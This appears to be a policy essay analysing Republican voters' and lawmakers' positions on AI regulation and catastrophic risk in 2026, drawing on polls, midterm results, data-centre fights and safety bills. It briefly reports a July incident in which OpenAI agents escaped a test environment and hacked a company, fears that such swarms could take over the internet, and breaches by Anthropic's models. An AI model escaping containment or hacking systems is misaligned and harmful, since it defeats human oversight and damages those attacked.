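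In March 2026, Napolitan News asked respondents whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country such as China take the lead. Forty-eight per cent of Republicans chose limited regulation, compared with 42 per cent of Democrats, although supporters of the AI dominance agenda would expect Republicans to choose strict rules. Nearly a quarter of all respondents were unsure.

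The gap between 77 and 48 per cent suggests that Republicans prefer safety tests to "strict" regulation that might set the US back in its race with China. It doesn't prove this, because the two polls also differed in their samples, dates and proposals. A pollster could measure the effect of the wording by asking random halves of one sample different versions of the same question.

China also affects what kind of regulation Republicans want. In a Fox News (2026) poll conducted on 15–18 May, 77 per cent of Republicans and 83 per cent of Democrats put protecting the public interest first. But six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to set AI rules independently of other countries, while six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with them. A Republican who wants tough rules on OpenAI may therefore still reject the treaty that Sanders proposed. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were also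 more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competition with China important.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a September poll of 2,051 adults, most of whom worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down as well.

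### Agreement without a changed vote

When a pollster asks about AI, Republicans can say it needs more regulation without giving up a tax cut or their preferred immigration policy, but they give up both if they vote for a Democrat because of AI. Politicians therefore have more reason to respond to a changed vote than to a poll.

In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better. Among Republicans, 84 per cent chose their own party and 13 per cent chose the Democrats. Those figures probably overstate Republicans' enthusiasm for their party's policy, because nearly everyone picked one of the two parties. When the AP-NORC pollsters let people say they trusted neither party, 39 per cent of all adults said so.

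Trump's approval ratings on AI complicate the populists' claim to speak for his base. About six in ten Republicans in the ABC poll identified with his Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, and 80 per cent of them approved of how he was handling AI. Among other Republicans, 49 per cent approved and 50 per cent disapproved. MAGA Republicans were also the group most supportive of new data centres, at 53 per cent. Even so, Bannon's audience may well include many people who fear AI.

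Some of that approval is surely loyalty to Trump. Together, the ABC figures imply that about two-thirds of all Republicans approved of his handling of AI, while 54 per cent said the government was not regulating it enough. At least a fifth of Republicans must therefore have approved of Trump's handling of AI while wanting more of the regulation he opposed.

Republican voters can reject an officeholder's position on AI in a primary without helping the Democrats, as Fiefia's supporters could in Utah. In a general election, they have to weigh AI against all the other issues that divide the parties.

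### What the exit poll asked

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 on 3 November 2026 and took the Senate 56 to 44. They also gained six governorships, giving them 30 and their first majority of governorships since 2011.

AI and data centres came last among five issues when NBC News' exit poll asked voters how much each had mattered to them. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reported that 56 per cent called the subject a crucial or major factor in their House vote, compared with 90 per cent for government corruption and 89 per cent for the cost of living. According to MeriTalk, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans rated AI and data centres that highly.

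News reports described the item differently. Bolt (2026), in *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning*, reproduced a table from the journalist Tim Alberta that labels it "AI & data centers". Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, gave the same results for "data centers" alone, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) called the item "AI data centers". The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* reported that 56 per cent had called the issue "major", combining the 23 per cent who answered "crucial" with the 33 per cent who answered "major". The label in Alberta's table may not be the full question that voters saw. If they read "AI data centers", they may have thought only about buildings.

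Even the broadest wording cannot isolate fear of superintelligence, because the question measures how much the subject mattered to voters, not which side they took. A voter angry about an electricity bill, a voter afraid of losing control of AI and a Republican who wanted more data centres to beat China could all answer "crucial".

Other polling suggests that people associate data centres mostly with local problems. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers, describes their August 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, in which 52 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats opposed having data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Another 13 per cent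 expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers, the only one of these answers that could include fear of superintelligence.

Brendan Steinhauser, whose group had prepared advertisements about AI going "rogue", explained the anger in a similar way. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for people's fear of losing their jobs, rising energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs".

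Opposition to data centres is partly about AI. A CBS News exit poll (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. But "harm" could mean unemployment or scams, not only a system that escapes human control.

### Did AI cost the Republicans Congress?

The best evidence that AI hurt Republicans is the August poll. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. In Ohio, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor" around Senator Jon Husted's neck, and he lost to Sherrod Brown.

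That association does not show which came first. Trump praised data centres loudly, so some voters who had already turned against him may have come to oppose data centres for that reason. The CBS exit poll also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly Republican.

Voters had many other reasons to punish the president's party. In a separate exit poll article, CBS News (2026) reported that most voters thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration enforcement had gone too far and military action against Iran was wrong. More voters said their finances had worsened over two years than said so in the previous election. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026), using an Associated Press survey of more than 100,000 voters, found that most had suffered at least moderate hardship from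 inflation.

Very few voters ranked AI first. An NBC poll in October found that 3 per cent of voters considered AI data centres the country's most important issue, according to Reason. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, cited a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1 per cent called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. These figures are compatible with NBC's 56 per cent because voters in the exit poll could call all five issues crucial, including ones that did not decide their vote.

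Evidence from the campaign was mixed. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, which published the poll, campaigns on climate change and had called data centres a "huge opportunity" for candidates. Reason, which supports data centres, reported that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggested that Republicans had turned against data centres too, leaving Democrats less to attack. For example, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had promoted his state as a centre of AI development, announced a halt to new data-centre permits, but he still lost.

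Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters wanted, because each covers a single issue. Of 41 measures on data centres, most of them restrictions, opponents won at least 39. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 per cent of voters approved a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Voters there could support the ban and still vote for a Republican for Congress on the same ballot.

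## How many Republican officeholders take catastrophic AI risk seriously?

More than a dozen Republicans in Congress, about one in twenty, said in September 2026 that they took the dangers of AI seriously, days after Trump had called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX". Few of them described a catastrophe in their own words, and only a handful of Republicans had sponsored or cosponsored bills that would make AI developers guard against one. More probably worry privately, since Republicans who disagree with Trump about AI have often kept quiet.

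### A weekend of warnings

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026), the heads of three leading AI companies called over the weekend of 12 September for companies to work together to "pace the frontier", which meant slowing down the most advanced models. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. A former Anthropic researcher had just warned that AI could cause human extinction. Amodei cited an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked a private company. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

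Trump responded on Monday 14 September in a series of posts. According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, he likened the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. No federal law required developers to test their models or withhold dangerous ones, though prosecutors can punish a company that breaks into someone's computers.

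Vance took Trump's side. The American Conservative reported that he called the warnings a "Trojan horse" that could bring in regulations harmful to the country. He had made much the same argument in Paris in February 2025. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the response of David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, as telling the companies to slow themselves down.

Even if the companies' motives are selfish, Sacks's advice is flawed because a company that slows down alone does nothing about its rivals' models and may lose customers to those rivals. The executives had asked for a joint slowdown, which would avoid that problem.

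Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with Sacks. He said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China. He also tried to narrow Trump's statement, saying the hoax was only the claim that everybody would be dead in ten years, but Trump's post also dismissed "all other things bad".

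Johnson did tell reporters that Congress "may need to do something", and he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI labs to meet. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". He had also admitted on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026).

### What the dozen said

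The broadcaster MS NOW spoke to Republican lawmakers that week about Trump's posts, and more than a dozen said they took AI's risks seriously. MS NOW called this "an unusually broad break" with the president. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) repeated the report on 18 September and named seven of the lawmakers.

Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax. It's a real thing." Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina also rejected the word "hoax", and Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described a "Terminator risk" in which AI systems become something like "an independent species" and "no longer work for us". Josh Hawley and Representative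 Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI.

In the quotes Raw Story published, only Kennedy described loss of control. Cramer was talking about public opinion. A member who refuses to call catastrophic risk a hoax may still think it unlikely, and many people want Congress to regulate chatbots without expecting them to cause a catastrophe.

Tillis's alarm about AI has not made him a strong supporter of regulation. He cast the only vote to keep the moratorium in July 2025. In September 2026 he told Roll Call that the industry should start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, and that Congress could then turn some of its rules into law. His position is fairly close to Johnson's, although Tillis thought the president was wrong about the danger.

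Republicans held 53 Senate seats and roughly 220 House seats, about 273 in all. The "more than a dozen" worried members MS NOW reported would be at least 13, or just under 5 per cent of them. The seven whom Raw Story named would be under 3 per cent. Both percentages are minimums. MS NOW talked to lawmakers but did not poll the whole party, so the share of worried members among those it asked must have been higher than 5 per cent.

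Silence from the other 260 or so doesn't show that they agreed with Trump, because some Republicans who disliked his AI policy avoided criticizing it publicly. A day after Trump signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws, no Republican in Congress who had urged caution about AI had condemned it, according to The Center Square's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails*. Hawley had attacked the same idea weeks before. Raw Story reported that The Hill found Republicans who were unhappy with the order but were "holding back from criticizing the president directly".

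Republican officeholders' silence on catastrophic AI risk could reflect either private concern or indifference. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group that is very worried about AI, guesses that "many more" Republican senators are "quietly sympathetic", though the group admits this is only a guess. The American Conservative's view that most elected Republicans have thought little about AI fits the silence equally well.

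Some Republicans rejected the warnings outright. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found members who dismissed them as a money grab and trusted the technology more than the companies selling it. Distrust of Big Tech, which had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, now led Republicans to discount a warning because it came from AI executives. The old worry about China also persisted. Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026) described lawmakers divided over whether slowing down would let China win.

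### Thune and Cruz

John Thune and Ted Cruz mattered more than most of the dozen because they largely controlled which bills the Senate considered. Reporters asked Thune, the majority leader, whether AI was an existential threat to humanity. He answered a slightly milder question, saying on 14 September that AI carried "potential consequential risks" and that for the most advanced models "guardrails there make sense to me". He also complained that some people always talk up the worst case.

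Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a bill that would make companies guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight, according to Kight and colleagues. It built on a bill that the two had got through committee in the previous Congress. But Thune wanted a "light touch" and doubted whether the new bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw nothing ready for a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their weekly Republican lunch, held the day after Trump's posts, had not covered AI regulation in any depth.

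Cruz shifted more sharply. He had written the Senate's version of the moratorium in 2025, and Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* still counted him among those content to let AI companies police themselves. In September 2026, he told CNN that the executives' warnings were "scary as hell" and that "we need substantially more regulation when it comes to AI". He was helping Thune with the Klobuchar bill, and he told Roll Call that his Commerce Committee was "working hard" towards a possible session to vote on AI bills.

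Cruz may have changed his mind less than it appears. In June 2025, campaigners against the moratorium already counted him among the conservatives who warned of "rogue" AI. He may have feared the technology for some time while opposing most of the rules proposed for it. His committee had held Hawley's testing bill for a year without acting on it. Scheduling a vote on that bill, or on one with similar duties, would be much better evidence of a change of mind than an interview.

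### Bills, letters and a caucus

Nathaniel Moran of Texas has moved further than Cruz on catastrophic risk, with much less publicity. At the June 2025 hearing he asked what red line America should draw for China. By September 2026 he had a bill with the California Democrat Ted Lieu that would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. No Republican had asked for such power over American companies at the 2025 hearings. A switch might not be enough, since turning off a model in its maker's data centre would not stop copies running elsewhere. The bill would still do more than Hawley's, which would not let the government stop a release.

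On 19 November Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, started the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Whitesides, 2026) describes it as the first congressional caucus focused on AI safety and innovation. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the founders wrote of "loss of control over advanced systems" and cited the July attack and breaches by Anthropic's models. Members plan to write bills together and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

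The caucus's 26 founding members included seven Republicans, about 3 per cent of the party's House members. Joining carries little political risk, since a caucus can't bring a bill to a vote and this one promises "targeted" solutions that will not harm innovation. But the caucus lists loss of control among its reasons for existing, so the seven committed themselves to more than members who only told a reporter that AI was not a hoax.

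Other Republicans asked questions or sent letters. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to the Associated Press's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). At a hearing in September 2025, he had mainly asked about people whose education AI had made worthless. Eric Burlison of Missouri had read out a warning about an "intelligence explosion" at that hearing, but he spent part of the roundtable comparing a panellist's factories to *Star Trek* and asking how districts could attract AI firms.

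Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, the Republican co-chair of the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), joined a 24 September letter to Trump calling for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting. Trump had no interest in a global agreement on restricting AI. According to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026), he said his government "totally rejects" what he called "a globalist scheme of control".

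The table lists leading Republicans who broke with Trump's position that AI needs no new rules. "Strongest act" means the most demanding action each had taken by November 2026. Bills and investigations rank above statements.

| Republican | Main ground | Strongest act | Changed after 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Josh Hawley | Children, jobs and catastrophic risk | Bill on federal testing; investigation of OpenAI | Partly: added a pause on data centres |
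| Sen. Marsha Blackburn | Children and consumers, later catastrophic risk | Bill: cosponsored Hawley's testing bill | Yes |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran | Catastrophic risk | Bill: kill switch and federal power to shut models down | Yes |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte | Catastrophic risk, with preemption | Bill: the FRONTIER Act | No clear change |
| Sen. John Thune | Catastrophic risk | Bill in preparation with Klobuchar | No |
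| Sen. Ted Cruz | Catastrophic risk | Statement, and work on Thune's bill | Yes |
| Sen. John Kennedy | Catastrophic risk | Statement: "Terminator risk" | Unclear |
| Sen. Thom Tillis | Catastrophic risk | Statement: "not a hoax" | Partly: voted to keep the moratorium in 2025 |
| Rep. Eli Crane | Catastrophic risk | Statement: question about "our own destruction" | Yes |
| Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick | Catastrophic risk | Statement: letter to Trump | Unclear |
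| Gov. Ron DeSantis | Children and consumers | Bill: signed state limits on building data centres | Partly: added data centres |

The table includes no votes. Roll Call reported in September that none of the bipartisan safety bills had enough support to reach the floor. Without floor votes, members don't have to choose publicly between Trump and the bills' sponsors, which makes it harder to tell where Republicans stand.

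### Conviction, ambition, elections and money

Conviction best explains why several Republicans acted before AI was an obvious way to win votes, or when they had nothing to gain. Hawley introduced his testing bill in September 2025, Thune had worked on AI legislation for years, and Tillis was retiring. Conviction also fits the case of Moran, whose interest in AI systems that build their own successors dates from the June 2025 hearing.

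The American Conservative has another explanation for why the best-known critics dissent, which is the 2028 presidential race. It expects Vance to run as a defender of technology with Trump's apparent support, which leaves his rivals room to run as critics of it. It names Cruz, DeSantis and Hawley as likely rivals and notes that Cruz already attacks Vance indirectly by attacking Tucker Carlson, the vice president's friend.

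DeSantis fits this account well. Besides limiting data centres, he banned Flock's licence-plate cameras from state highways, though he had once supported them as a tool against crime. The magazine suggests that public anger persuaded him. Cruz fits too, at least in his timing. Hawley fits less well, since he has campaigned against large technology companies since Trump's first term. Ambition cannot explain the positions of Moran, Kennedy, Cramer or Norman, none of whom the magazine mentions as a presidential contender, and a senator who does want to be president may also be frightened of AI.

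Strategists had warned for almost a year that the issue could cost Republicans votes. NOTUS reported that Chapin Fay told congressional leaders in a December 2025 memo that banning AI regulation before the midterms was risky. Conservative policy adviser Brad Littlejohn told NOTUS he expected more Republicans to "try to find their voice on the issue". In September 2026 Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, wrote to candidates that "unqualified support for building more AI data centres is a losing position". He also cautioned them against treating local objections as ignorant, shortly after Trump had called people who wanted to block data centres "backwards and poor".

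ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reported on 18 September that Trump was at odds with many Republican midterm candidates on AI and data centres. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who later lost his race for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's letter had convinced him "we must slow down development".

Fabrizio's memo was about data centres, though, and fear of voters has mostly produced bills about electricity. In the week of Trump's "HOAX" posts, the House passed a bill on how data centres affect electricity costs, but none on the AI models they run. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would protect ratepayers and change federal permitting, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The chamber had only 47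 Democrats, so at least 26 Republicans must have voted to take it up. Some of them may have cared more about faster permits than cheaper power.

Hawley's call for a national data centre moratorium, two days later, belongs with these bills. He included it in a list of proposals for Senate Republicans unsure how to use their last six weeks in the majority, alongside defunding Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax and paying for rural hospitals. He was the first Republican senator to back such a pause, according to the Washington Examiner article reproduced on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. His spokesperson said the moratorium should last until Congress guaranteed taxpayers "no rate increases".

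A pause in building data centres would slow AI development, because companies need more of them to train and run larger models. People who fear superintelligence might therefore welcome it. But Hawley would end the pause once Congress had settled electricity prices, even if nobody had yet tested a model for loss of control. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) described the call as consistent with his earlier positions but a reaction to the party's losses. That seems right, because he had sponsored a bill in February that would make data centres supply their own power and another in September against giving them tax breaks in poor areas, but he demanded a stop to all building only after the election.

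Hawley's investigation of OpenAI is better evidence of concern about catastrophe, since Basu reported that Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". But he told Raw Story that his testing bill was "pretty modest", and he argued for it mainly as a way to track national security risks.

Technology money, such as the Leading the Future fund and Peter Thiel's support for Vance's Senate campaign, pushes Republicans away from concern about AI risk. Time reported, according to The Week, that technology leaders had once seemed able to "tip the 2026 midterms". Some conservatives quoted by The Irish Times blamed access more than donations. They thought Sacks had too much influence on Trump, who had also grown close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

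Money might explain why so many Republicans say nothing, but not why others speak up. Its influence is also hard to separate from that of belief. According to The American Conservative, Vance sincerely regards AI development as good for the country. If so, donors may have supported him because he already agreed with them. Comparing donations to members with their later statements, and with their votes if Congress holds them, would help to tell the two apart.

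The dispute over chip exports suggests that the industry's influence over Republicans has limits. In November, after a spying scandal around Huang, Johnson supported adding restrictions on chip sales to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump had lobbied Nvidia's board to give Huang his job back. Johnson, the speaker who defended Trump's "HOAX" posts, was thus willing to confront the world's leading AI chipmaker over the danger from China.

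### What the White House offered

The administration made some concessions in 2026, all voluntary for companies. In June, Executive Order 14409 included measures on national security risks but ruled out compulsory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. Trump later set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

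These measures narrowed the gap a little. The president would not need outside auditors or a report on risks if he thought every danger was imaginary. Two weeks before the accord, Hawley credited the administration with doing some testing informally and said he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Tillis and Johnson, who both wanted the industry to go first, got roughly what they had asked for.

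The two sides disagreed about legal duties as much as before. Hawley's and Moran's bills would impose them on companies, while the accord was a promise that companies could break without violating the law.

The government had also become less able to check on the companies. By November, CAISI, the testing centre that the 2025 action plan relied on, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked that the centre's staff report to it informally. Supporters of the change hoped it would bring the centre more money and attention, while critics feared officials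 would soften its findings to please the industry.

A binding law would need many more Republicans than have spoken up so far. The new caucus began with seven. Overriding a Trump veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, as 80,000 Hours points out. Even if every Democrat in the next Congress voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join them.
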